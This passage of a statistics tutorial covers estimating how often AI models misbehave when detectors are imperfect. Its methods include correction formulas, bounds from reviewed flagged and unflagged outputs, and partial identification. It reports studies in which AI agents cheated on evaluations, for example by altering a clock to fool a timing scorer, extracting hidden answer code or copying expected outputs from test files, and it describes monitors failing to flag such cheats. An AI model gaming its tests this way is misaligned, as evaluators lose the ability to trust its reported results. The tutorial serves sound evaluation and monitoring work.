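### Impossible estimates

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative when the flag rate is below the measured false-positive rate, and above 100% when the flag rate exceeds the measured sensitivity. In the running example, any count below 100 flags gives a negative estimate. Sampling error alone can cause a negative estimate when prevalence is close to zero, and evaluators normally replace it with 0.

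Truncation can hide a serious mismatch between the validation set and the model being evaluated. Suppose the detector had flagged only 20 of the 10,000 outputs. The estimate would be −0.9%, and both the plain interval (about −1.6% to −0.2%) and the Lang–Reiczigel interval would be entirely below zero. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of outputs should flag about 100, so a count of 20 is strong evidence that its false-positive rate is lower on this model than on the validation set. After truncation, the report would give a prevalence of 0% with an interval from 0% to 0%, which looks like a very precise finding that the behaviour never occurs. The evaluator should therefore also publish the untruncated estimate.

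Truncating negative estimates to 0 also makes averages too high. When an evaluator does this across many rare behaviours, it raises the estimates that fell below 0 but leaves those that came out too high unchanged. Maximum-likelihood methods that restrict prevalence to possible values avoid negative estimates, but they can't correct for a validation set that doesn't match the data being evaluated. When a detector flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less whatever the error rates are. Human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects in the batch with no flags from *Catching One in Five*.

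### Weak detectors and small validation sets

Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. When J is 0.89, errors grow by about 12%. When J is 0.14, as for GPT-5.2 in one of the Chatbot Arena pairings, they grow about sevenfold. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero and, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes, gives no estimate.

Because J is itself an estimate, the correction can become unreliable even before J reaches zero. In *Catching One in Five*, a judge catches only about 18% to 22% of defects and flags 10% of conversations. The corrected prevalence ranges from 29% to 56% across those sensitivities and a range of assumed specificities. With a small validation set, the estimate of J can even be negative for a detector that is better than chance, which reverses the direction of the correction. As Flor and colleagues point out, the corrected prevalence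 can still fall between 0% and 100%, so an evaluator who looks only at that figure might not notice the reversal.

Even with a good detector, correcting the flag rate can make the estimate worse on average, because correction removes bias but adds variance from the validation set. Statisticians often measure the combined effect by the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the running example, if the true prevalence is 2.25%, correction reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 0.77 to 0.40 percentage points. With only a tenth as many validation labels, the corrected estimate's typical error would be about 1.13 points, so the uncorrected flag rate would be closer to the truth on average.

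The flag rate is also more accurate than the corrected estimate near the crossing point, where it has no bias to remove. At a prevalence of 9.1%, its typical error in the running example would be 0.29 points, and correction would raise this to 0.55. Lee and colleagues prove that correction reduces bias once the validation set is large enough, about 30 labels when sensitivity and specificity are both 60%. Their proof covers only bias, and an estimate with little bias can still be far from the truth in any one evaluation.

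A small validation set is still a poor reason to publish the flag rate as prevalence. The flag rate's bias depends on the same badly measured error rates, so the evaluator can't say how large the bias is or put a valid interval around the flag rate. The corrected interval would be wide, but collecting more labels would narrow it.

### An applied example: comparing AI and human reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the correction to study how often reviewers of scientific papers raise the same criticism. They compared the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews by three AI models. This produced 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many for people to read, so GPT-5.4 judged whether the two criticisms in each pair were the same.

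The team measured the judge's errors on 164 pairs with human labels. It recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs, for a sensitivity of 87.1%, and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, for a specificity of 96.8%. J is therefore 0.84. These are the rates before and after correction:

| Who wrote the two criticisms | Judged the same | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
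| A human and an AI | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the rate for human reviewers but hardly changes the rate for AI models, because the judge's crossing point is about 20%. In one of the paper's main comparisons, two AI models agree about three and a half times as often as two humans before correction, and about six times as often after it. Kim and colleagues report the corrected figure.

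That ratio depends heavily on the three validation pairs, out of 94, that the judge wrongly matched. With two wrong matches the ratio would be about five, and with four it would be about nine. The evidence that AI models agree with each other more often than humans do is much stronger, because the two intervals are far apart. Publishing the uncorrected rates beside the corrected ones, as the team did, lets readers check how much of a result comes from the correction.

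The team calculated the intervals by resampling whole papers. The variance formula is valid only for independent pairs, but pairs from the same paper share the same criticisms, and some papers have obvious faults that every reviewer mentions. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the share of pairs judged the same. It also drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, with as much random variation as samples of 70 and 94 would have, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Runs on the same task aren't independent either, so evaluators who run a model many times on each of a few tasks can resample by task.

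Unlike the Lang–Reiczigel adjustment, resampling doesn't protect against very small counts. If the judge had made no false matches in validation, every resampling round would have used a specificity of 100%. The validation set also contained no pairs in which both criticisms came from humans, so the 3.4% relies on error rates measured on other kinds of pair. Kim and colleagues call the assumption that those rates also apply to human–human pairs "plausible but untested".

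## Building bounds from flagged and unflagged outputs

A correction based on a separate validation set relies on error rates measured on other outputs. An evaluator can avoid relying on those rates by having people review the tested model's own outputs, both flagged and unflagged. The confirmed flags give a minimum for prevalence, and reviewing a random sample of the unflagged outputs gives an upper limit on how many cases the detector missed.

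### Both outcomes in the running example

The detector flagged 300 of the 10,000 outputs. Suppose reviewers read all 300 and confirm that 200 show the behaviour. Prevalence is then at least 200/10,000, or 2.0%, whatever the detector's sensitivity and specificity are. If nobody has read the 9,700 unflagged outputs, all of them could show the behaviour too. Reviewers have ruled out only the other 100 flagged outputs, so prevalence could be as high as 9,900/10,000, or 99%.

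Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, starts from the same reasoning, applied to COVID-19, and traces it to 1989 work by the economist Charles Manski. If every positive test is right, the number of people who tested positive is the minimum number infected. Without further assumptions, everyone else might also be infected, so the upper bound is 100%. A larger test doesn't narrow these bounds.

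Reading some of the unflagged outputs does help. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 of the 9,700 at random and reviewers find the behaviour in 2 of them. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out an exact 95% interval (also called a Clopper–Pearson interval) for 2 in 1,000. It runs from 0.024% to 0.72%. If the true miss rate among unflagged outputs were 0.72%, a sample of 1,000 would contain two cases or fewer only 2.5% of the time.
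2. Multiply both limits by 9,700. The unflagged outputs contain between about 2 and 70 cases.
3. Add the 200 confirmed flags, for a total of 202 to 270 cases.
4. Divide by 10,000. Prevalence is between 2.0% and 2.7%.

The best single estimate is 200 cases plus 0.2% of the 9,700 unflagged outputs, which gives about 219 cases, or 2.19%. This is close to the corrected estimate of 2.25% but doesn't use the validation set.

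The upper end depends on how many unflagged outputs people read. In this table, they keep finding cases at about the same rate of 2 per 1,000:

| Unflagged outputs read | Cases found | Upper limit on the miss rate among unflagged outputs | Upper end for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 1 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.72% | 2.7% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.51% | 2.5% |
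| 4,000 | 8 | 0.39% | 2.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from reading a modest sample. Reading the first hundred outputs lowers the upper end by more than 93 percentage points, while going from 2,000 to 4,000 lowers it by about 0.1.

These limits describe the 10,000 outputs in the test. To describe the model's behaviour more generally, an evaluator must also allow for the number of cases varying between sets of 10,000 outputs. That widens the range to roughly 1.9% to 2.8%, which is still narrower than the Lang–Reiczigel interval of 1.4% to 3.0% from the validation set. It is also much narrower than the range the evaluator would get by ignoring the detector and having people read 1,300 outputs drawn at random from the whole test, which would extend about 0.8 points either side of the estimate. But this method requires people to read a new set of outputs for every model, whereas an evaluator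 can reuse a validation set for as long as the detector's error rates stay the same.

If there are too many flagged outputs to read, reviewers can read a random sample of them too. If they read 100 of the 300 and confirm 67, the exact interval for precision runs from about 57% to 76%, and the lower end for prevalence falls from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The evaluator is combining two intervals, either of which could be wrong. Calculating each at 97.5% confidence instead of 95% keeps the combined risk of error to 5%.

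### Why the sample has to be random

Reviewers often prefer to read the cases that look most doubtful. This finds more errors per hour, but it can't give an upper bound, because the doubtful cases don't represent the rest. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that could take forbidden shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two language models as judges and compared them with 31 human labels. The researchers focused on difficult cases, especially those where the judges disagreed. After they set aside unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of the remaining 25. They call this a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Applying the 24% error rate to every run would probably overstate how often the judges are wrong.

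Agreement between the judges would be a poor substitute for human labels. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs, but the human label differed from theirs in five of the 23 labelled cases where they agreed.

An evaluator can combine targeted and random reading. In the running example, reviewers might first read the 200 unflagged outputs that came closest to the detector's cut-off. Any cases they found would raise the minimum directly. They would then read a random sample of the remaining 9,500 to set the upper bound.

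Assuming a miss rate among unflagged outputs doesn't replace measuring it. Stoye criticises an earlier COVID-19 study by Manski and Molinari that assumed between 10% and 40% of people with negative tests were infected. With that assumption, the upper bound on prevalence could never fall below 40%, whatever the test results. Even if every test had come back negative, at least 10% of those tested would have counted as infected. An evaluator who assumes that 1% to 5% of unflagged outputs show a behaviour has the same problem, because nearly all the outputs are unflagged and the assumption therefore largely determines the result. Stoye prefers to assume a range for sensitivity, which doesn't directly restrict prevalence.

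### Reading only the flags

Many evaluators have people read only the flagged outputs. This is a sensible way to find examples and remove false alarms, but it does not lower the upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems on which they could cheat, for example by copying expected answers out of a test file. For three commercial agents, the team flagged suspicious solutions using five language-model judges, hidden tests and a check for edited test files. People then reviewed every solution that any of these methods flagged. The team correctly calls the result a lower bound on prevalence. It also spot-checked some unflagged solutions but doesn't report how many, and it assumes the rest contained no cheating. Readers could have calculated an upper bound from the number checked and the number of cheats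 found, provided the team had chosen the solutions at random.

Gabor and colleagues think few cheating solutions could have passed both the visible and the hidden tests without a judge noticing. But some attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests. The hidden tests miss these attempts because they flag a run only when its solution passes the visible tests and then fails the hidden ones.

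Reviewing only flagged outputs also makes detectors look more sensitive than they are. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 caught every cheat that reviewers had confirmed. But a cheat could normally be confirmed only if at least one detector had flagged it, so a cheat that all of them missed would not lower any detector's measured sensitivity.

Reviewers who read only flagged outputs can miss many cases of a behaviour. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It tested OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and first looked only at runs with suspiciously high scores. In the three groups of tasks where those runs contained cheating, METR then read every run and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores.

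On HCAST, a larger set of software tasks, METR used a language model to flag runs and had people review the flags. It reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs but says it may have missed some cheating. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring code there, but says harder tasks or a different set-up could also explain the gap. METR also searched the RE-Bench runs more thoroughly, which may explain part of the gap. For the search to explain most of it, the HCAST monitor would have to have missed nearly all the cheating, which is unlikely.

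METR also compared the two detectors on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language-model monitor found four cheats and the check for high scores found three. Two of these were the same, so together they found five. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two searches, and the same method gives an estimate of 4 × 3/2 = 6 cheats here, which suggests that both detectors missed one. But the method assumes that the detectors miss cases independently. If both tend to overlook subtle cheating, the estimate is too low, and five cases are far too few to tell whether they do.

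Later in the same year, METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of AI agents at work. Reviewers had read 2,690 of them. METR presumed that the other 8,229 were benign, but it estimated from the reviewed records that about 6% of these labels were wrong. That would be nearly 500 records, compared with 103 confirmed examples of models cheating without being prompted to. METR doesn't use the label frequencies in MALT to measure how common the behaviours are, because it had searched for examples. Even so, a small error rate across many unreviewed records can mean more missed examples than confirmed ones.

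Some of the cheats that monitors miss are obvious to a person. In one MALT record, an agent had to make a program run faster, and it changed the clock so that the scoring code would measure a thousandth of the true running time. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the run 0 out of 10 for cheating, with the explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

Monitor developers can reduce the problem by setting monitors to flag too much. CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models, for example by having them flag every internet search, and then removing the false alarms by hand. People then read more of the outputs, so the confirmed count gets closer to the true count. How much can be flagged depends on how much time the human reviewers have. METR estimated that it could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best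 monitor caught 87% of the cheating in MALT's reviewed records.

The cases that people don't review may also be the least familiar ones. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a monitor that rates the severity of misbehaviour by OpenAI's coding agents from 0 to 4. People mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To test how the monitor would handle new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions and ran it again on examples of that kind. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at 3, so most would have fallen below the level people usually review. OpenAI is developing further checks to bring unusual cases with lower ratings to reviewers.

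Some researchers instead state which way their detector tends to err. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Ren and colleagues present their rates as lower bounds because their detector missed 39% of the cheats experts had confirmed. Naboulsi's own judge searched the web to check whether cited works existed. When its searches became less reliable, it failed to confirm some real works, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. As with AISI's monitor, neither kind of bound is reliable unless evaluators have checked both flagged and unflagged outputs.

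AISI's results on cheating show how few transcripts reviewers might need to read. The Decoder reports that 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs were flagged. Suppose reviewers confirmed all 67, then read a random 100 of the 408 unflagged runs and found one more cheat. The upper limit on the miss rate among unflagged runs would be about 5.4%, or 22 runs, and reviewers could report that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in between 14% and 19% of runs. Reading 100 long transcripts is slow, but if reviewers read no unflagged runs, the upper bound is 100%.

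### When reviewers make mistakes

The minimum of 2.0% is valid only if the reviewers were right about the 200 outputs they confirmed. If 20 of those do not show the behaviour, the confirmed flags support a minimum of only 1.8%. If the reviewers wrongly rejected some flags, the minimum is still valid, but the upper end is too low because the calculation treats all 100 rejected flags as false. If 30 of them were correct, the upper end would be 3.0% instead of 2.7%.

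A correct flag can easily look like a false positive. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested language-model judges on answers that were supposed to be based on supplied documents. The researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer and labelled whether the answer adopted it, but they asked the judges to find any factual error. When a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim, the flag counted as a false positive. The researchers reviewed 25 of these flags and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different factual error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

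Reviewers can also disagree about what counts. In one METR task, agents often wrote code to look for the answers to a programming contest, which weren't there. METR counted this as cheating but acknowledges that others might not. It says cheating is easy to recognise when a model describes its own strategy, but can otherwise require knowledge of the task and a careful reading of the code. It expects people may become less reliable at recognising cheating as models improve.

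Cases that reviewers miss matter most among the unflagged outputs, where the remaining cases are likely to be the hardest to recognise. If reviewers notice only half the cases in the sample of 1,000, the upper limit on the miss rate doubles from 0.72% to 1.44%. The unflagged outputs could then contain about 140 cases instead of 70, and the upper end for prevalence would rise from 2.7% to 3.4%. False finds only raise the upper end, which makes it more cautious. But a reviewer who wrongly confirms 2 in every 1,000 outputs that don't show the behaviour would report about two finds even if the sample contained no real cases, so two finds are weak evidence that the detector missed anything.

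Evaluators can check for both kinds of mistake by having a second person label the confirmed cases, the rejected flags and part of the unflagged sample without seeing the first person's verdicts. Naboulsi acknowledges that one person supplied all the human labels in the citation study, so it could not measure agreement between reviewers. Even reviewers who agree can both miss the same well-hidden cheat. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully without being caught, but a cheat that fooled the reviewers would appear in its records as an ordinary success.

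### When a flag changes the score

Many evaluators look for cheating because they want to measure something else, such as how many tasks a model can complete. They then have to decide how to score the flagged runs. Take an invented test of 200 runs in which the model passes 120, and suppose a detector flags 30 of those passes as cheating:

| Treatment of the 30 flagged passes | Calculation | Pass rate |
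|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 90/200 | 45% |
| Drop them | 90/170 | 53% |
| Count them as successes | 120/200 | 60% |

The choice can matter much more than this. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Here, cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbade. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. These are METR's estimates:

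| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Publishing only the first would have given an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates, because a confidence interval for one way of counting cheating doesn't include uncertainty about which way is right. METR instead used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

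The lowest of the three figures is not necessarily a true minimum. In the invented test, 45% would be the share of runs with honest passes only if the detector had found every cheat and flagged nothing else. Suppose that among passes its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%. It flagged 30 of 120 passes, or 25%, so the corrected share of passes that involved cheating is

(0.25 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.267

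Of the 120 passes, 32 were cheats and 88 were honest, so the clean pass rate is 88/200, or 44%. The 45% is too high because the detector missed about six cheats but wrongly flagged only about four honest passes. If the detector were worse at finding cheats, the clean pass rate could be much lower.

If nobody has read the 90 unflagged passes, the data alone can't rule out a clean pass rate of 0%. The evaluator can fix this with moderate effort by having people read all 120 passes. If the readers confirmed 26 of the 30 flags and found 6 cheats among the other 90 passes, the evaluator would get the same 88 honest passes without needing any error rates. People need to read the 80 failures only if the evaluator also wants to know how often the model tried to cheat.

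The upper figure of 60% is the maximum share of runs with honest passes, since only 120 runs passed. The model's ability may be higher, because a run in which it tries to cheat and fails counts as a failure under all three treatments, even if it could have solved the task honestly.

Dropping the flagged passes always gives a pass rate between these two bounds, because it assumes that the model would have passed those 30 runs honestly at the same rate as it passed the other 170. That assumption is doubtful if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

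Dropping flagged runs also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose 100 of the 200 runs were on easy tasks, with 80 passes and no flags, and 100 were on hard tasks, with 40 passes, 30 of them flagged. Without the flagged runs, the pass rate is 80% on easy tasks and 10/70, or 14%, on hard ones. Weighting the two equally, as in the original test, gives 47%. The overall pass rate of 53% is higher only because easy tasks now make up 100 of the 170 runs. METR couldn't have fixed its estimate by weighting alone, because dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of its long tasks.

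CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. The choice makes little difference when cheating is rare. If the invented test had 2 flagged passes instead of 30, the three treatments would give 59.0%, 59.6% and 60.0%. When cheating is common, automatic scoring turns every detector error into an error in the result, so reviewers still need to check both flagged and unflagged passes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, began giving flagged attempts a score of zero in part of its coding index in August 2026. According to Naboulsi, it hasn't published how often it does this.

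Refusals create a similar problem in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, which reports a multiple-choice test on the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. The models sometimes refused to answer or gave only a partial answer for safety reasons, so a low score might not mean they lacked the knowledge. OpenAI therefore reports both the original scores and the scores if every such response counted as a success. The higher figure matters more because the purpose is to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability.

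The card compares the models with an expert baseline of 80% and reports that GPT-5.5 scored below it "when we exclude refusals", which could mean either dropping refusals or counting them as wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and refuses 12. It scores 70% if refusals count as wrong, 79.5% if the evaluator drops them, and 82% if they count as successes. An evaluator who published only the 79.5% figure would report that the model fell just below the expert baseline, although the data are also consistent with a score above it.

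## Bounds from a range of possible detector error rates

Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs gives an upper bound on how many cases the detector missed, but people have to repeat the reading for every model. An evaluator who can't do that has to get the upper bound from an assumption about the detector. The evaluator works out every prevalence that fits both the data and an assumption they can defend, and reports the whole range. Economists call this approach partial identification.

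Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, call it misguided to publish a single estimate that depends on a poorly justified assumption. Recalculating the estimate under other strong assumptions, as researchers often do, helps little if those are unrealistic too. They prefer to start with a range based on weak assumptions that most people would accept, then add stronger assumptions so that readers can see how much each one narrows the range.

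In the running example, suppose again that reviewers confirm 200 of the 300 flags and read none of the 9,700 unflagged outputs. The upper bound then depends on what the evaluator is willing to assume:

| Assumption | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 99% |
| Unflagged outputs are no more likely to show the behaviour than flagged ones | 2.0% | 67% |
| Sensitivity is at least 50% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
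| Sensitivity is at least 82.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Few people would dispute the assumption about unflagged outputs, because any detector that is better than chance satisfies it, but it still allows two thirds of the outputs to show the behaviour. Manski and Molinari similarly assumed that COVID-19 was no more common among untested people than among tested people. This was plausible in early 2020, when most people needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. When Illinois had tested only 0.5% of its population, the assumption helped to lower the upper bound on the infection rate from nearly 100% to 51.7%. Assuming a minimum sensitivity narrows the range far more, so that assumption needs better evidence.

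### Assuming a range for the miss rate or for sensitivity

Manski and Molinari also had to allow for wrong test results. They assumed that every positive result was correct and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong, though they had little evidence for that range. News reports cited experts who put the false-negative rate at 30% or more, but Manski and Molinari couldn't tell whether this meant the share of negative results that were wrong or the share of infected people whom the test missed. They also cited a study of rapid flu tests in which about 15% of negative results were wrong. In a footnote, they noted that a researcher could assume a range for sensitivity instead.

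Stoye did so, using a range of 70% to 95%. By 16 March 2020, 9.2% of people tested in Illinois had tested positive. From these data, up to 45.5% of those tested could have been infected under Manski and Molinari's assumption, but at most 13.1% under Stoye's.

Stoye objects that an assumed miss rate largely fixes the answer in advance, and also points out that it implies a sensitivity, which researchers may forget to check. If 10% to 40% of the negative results in Illinois were wrong, the test caught only 20% to 50% of infections, well below what medical studies suggested. In New York, the implied sensitivity was 28% to 61% on 16 March and 63% to 87% on 6 April. These ranges don't overlap, so the assumption holds only if the test improved within three weeks. Stoye accepts that it might have improved, but thinks a method meant to rely on weak assumptions shouldn't require it.

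He also prefers sensitivity because medical researchers measure it directly, so an evaluator can support a range with published studies.

By 24 April, Manski and Molinari's assumption implied that at least 0.10% of infected people in Italy had died, close to the figures then circulating for flu. Stoye's implied at least 0.26%, so only his bounds clearly contradicted the claim, debated at the time, that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu.

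An evaluator can run Stoye's check on a detector. Suppose the evaluator assumes that 1% to 5% of the unflagged outputs in the running example show the behaviour. The detector would then have missed between 97 and 485 cases while correctly flagging 200, which implies a sensitivity between 29% and 67%. Its sensitivity in validation was 90%, so the evaluator would have to explain the difference or drop the assumption.

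Stoye's choice to bound sensitivity is better for evaluators who have to assume a range, because validation sets measure sensitivity. But a detector's sensitivity can vary. Stoye notes that a COVID-19 test may catch fewer infections among people without symptoms. Similarly, a monitor may catch fewer cheats when a model cheats more subtly. The range has to be wide enough to allow for this variation.

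### The corner rule

In the table above, reviewers had removed the false flags. If nobody has reviewed the flags, the evaluator needs a range for specificity as well as sensitivity. The lowest prevalence then comes from combining the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity, and the highest prevalence comes from combining the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity.

The corrected estimate is θ = (p + Sp − 1)/J. Its denominator, J = Se + Sp − 1, is the sum of two parts:

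J = (p + Sp − 1) + (Se − p)

Call the parts A = p + Sp − 1 and B = Se − p. The estimate is then

θ = A/(A + B)

Specificity appears only in A, and sensitivity only in B. Suppose that A is positive, meaning that the flag rate exceeds the false-positive rate, and that B is positive, meaning that sensitivity exceeds the flag rate. Raising sensitivity makes B larger, so θ falls. Raising specificity makes A a larger share of the total, so θ rises. The bounds are therefore

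lowest θ = (p + lowest Sp − 1)/(highest Se + lowest Sp − 1)

highest θ = (p + highest Sp − 1)/(lowest Se + highest Sp − 1)

Prevalence is lowest when many flags are false and the detector missed few cases, and highest when nearly all flags are correct and the detector missed many cases.

For the running example, the evaluator could take the ranges from exact 95% confidence intervals for the validation results. These intervals are 82.4% to 95.1% for sensitivity and 98.2% to 99.5% for specificity. The lowest prevalence is then 0.012/0.933, or about 1.3%, and the highest is 0.025/0.819, or about 3.1%.

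The lower bound is above zero only if the evaluator has evidence that the false-positive rate is below the flag rate. Suppose the evaluator knows only that specificity is at least 97%. If it is exactly 97%, the detector would flag 3% of outputs even if none showed the behaviour, so all 300 flags could be false and the lower bound is 0. The evaluator could have inferred this minimum specificity from the 3% flag rate alone, because a detector that is better than chance can't have a false-positive rate above its overall flag rate.

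Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, found this problem in antibody surveys from California. When he treated the test's error rates as unknown, the data were consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 2%. If the actual false-positive rate was close to its measured value of about 0.5%, the range narrowed to 0.7% to 1.5%.

### When the two error rates are linked

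The corner rule assumes that any sensitivity in the range can occur with any specificity, but sometimes the evidence rules out the corners. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) studies one such case, in which researchers measure a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes.

The trusted labels in a validation set can have the same weakness. In the running example, suppose the reviewers overlooked 10 cases among the 1,000 validation outputs that they labelled as free of the behaviour, and made no other mistakes. Of the 1,100 outputs, 110 then show the behaviour and 990 do not. The detector flagged 10 of those 1,000 outputs, but nobody knows how many of the flags fell on the overlooked cases:

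| Flags that fell on overlooked cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence implied by a 3% flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 90/110 = 81.8% | 980/990 = 99.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 95/110 = 86.4% | 985/990 = 99.5% | 2.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 100/110 = 90.9% | 990/990 = 100% | 3.3% |

Each flag that was right after all raises both sensitivity and specificity, so the possible pairs lie on a straight line when one rate is plotted against the other. The two ends of that line give the bounds on prevalence, 2.5% and 3.3%. The corner rule would give 2.2% to 3.7%, because it combines a sensitivity of 90.9% with a specificity of 99.0%, which would require the same ten flags to be both right and wrong. Obradović proves that ignoring a link of this kind always makes the bounds wider than necessary. Here the wider range also includes the corrected estimate of 2.25%, which assumes that the reviewers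 made no mistakes, and so hides the fact that this estimate falls outside the correct range.

The evaluator can narrow the bounds further with an assumption about whether the reviewers and the detector overlook the same cases. Obradović considers tests that tend to fail together, for example because both rely on the same kind of nasal swab. If the detector caught at most half of the cases that the reviewers overlooked, the upper bound on prevalence falls from 3.3% to 2.9%. That assumption is plausible for well-hidden cheating, but less so for a monitor like the one METR described, which missed a cheat that was obvious to a person.

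Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid COVID-19 test that had caught 84.6% of the infections found by a laboratory PCR test. Obradović assumed that the PCR test caught 90% of infections and gave no false positives, and that the rapid test was likely to miss the same infections. Under these assumptions, the rapid test's true sensitivity was between 76.1% and 80.0%, below the published 84.6%.

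### Adding sampling error

The bounds of 1.3% and 3.1% leave out the sampling error in the flag rate. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show how to construct a confidence interval that accounts for it. The evaluator has to decide whether this interval should have a 95% chance of containing the whole range between the true bounds, or only of containing the true prevalence.

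The interval must extend 1.96 standard errors beyond each bound to contain the whole range, but 1.645 are enough to contain the true prevalence when the bounds are far apart, because the true prevalence can't then be close to both. If it is at the upper bound, only an error at that end can exclude it, so the evaluator can allow the full 5% risk of error there. The evaluator doesn't know which bound the true prevalence is near, and so allows 5% at both ends.

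For the running example, the steps are:

1. Calculate the standard error of the flag rate, which is 0.171 percentage points.
2. Divide it by the value of J at each corner. This gives 0.183 points for the lower bound and 0.208 for the upper.
3. Multiply by 1.645, which gives margins of 0.30 and 0.34 points.
4. Subtract the first margin from the lower bound and add the other to the upper bound.

The interval for the true prevalence runs from about 1.0% to 3.4%. An interval for the whole range would run from 0.9% to 3.5%.

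The shorter interval fails when the bounds are close together, because an error at either end can then exclude the true value. If the bounds coincide, it contains the true prevalence only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore replace 1.645 with the number C that solves

Φ(C + Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, Δ is the gap between the bounds, and s is the larger of their standard errors. C is 1.96 when there is no gap, 1.77 when the gap is half a standard error, and almost exactly 1.645 once the gap exceeds a few standard errors. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) showed that this method's final result depends on a hidden assumption about how precisely the data determine one quantity in the calculation, and offered alternative intervals. In the running example the gap is more than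 eight standard errors, so the choice between these methods would make little difference.

These intervals all treat the ranges for sensitivity and specificity as certain. That is reasonable for limits the evaluator has assumed, but limits estimated from a finite validation set can be wrong by chance. To keep the combined risk of error to 5%, the evaluator can calculate intervals for the flag rate, sensitivity and specificity at 98.3% confidence each, and put their most extreme values into the corner rule. In the running example this gives about 0.6% to 3.8%, roughly twice the width of the Lang–Reiczigel interval of 1.4% to 3.0%. It is wider because it allows for all three rates being wrong at once, each in the direction that moves the bound furthest.

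An evaluator who is uncertain only because of sampling error should therefore use the Lang–Reiczigel interval. Bounds are more useful for questions that more labels of the same kind wouldn't answer, such as whether the detector works as well on a new model as it did in validation. An evaluator who thinks some error rates in the range are more likely than others can use a probability distribution instead.

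### OpenAI's deception figures for GPT-5

The GPT-5 system card contains enough information to calculate bounds on the rate of deception but not a corrected estimate, because OpenAI does not report its monitor's specificity. The card does report flag rates of about 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% for o3, and gives the monitor's precision as 81% and its recall as 84%. OpenAI published no prevalence estimates, so the ones below are calculated from these four figures.

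Writing f for the unknown false-positive rate, the prevalence of deception in gpt-5-thinking's responses is

θ = (0.021 − f)/(0.84 − f)

The false-positive rate must be between 0% and 2.1%, the share of responses that the monitor flagged. If it is 0%, every flag is right and prevalence is 0.021/0.84, or 2.5%. If it is 2.1%, every flag could be false and prevalence is 0%. The published figures are therefore consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 2.5%.

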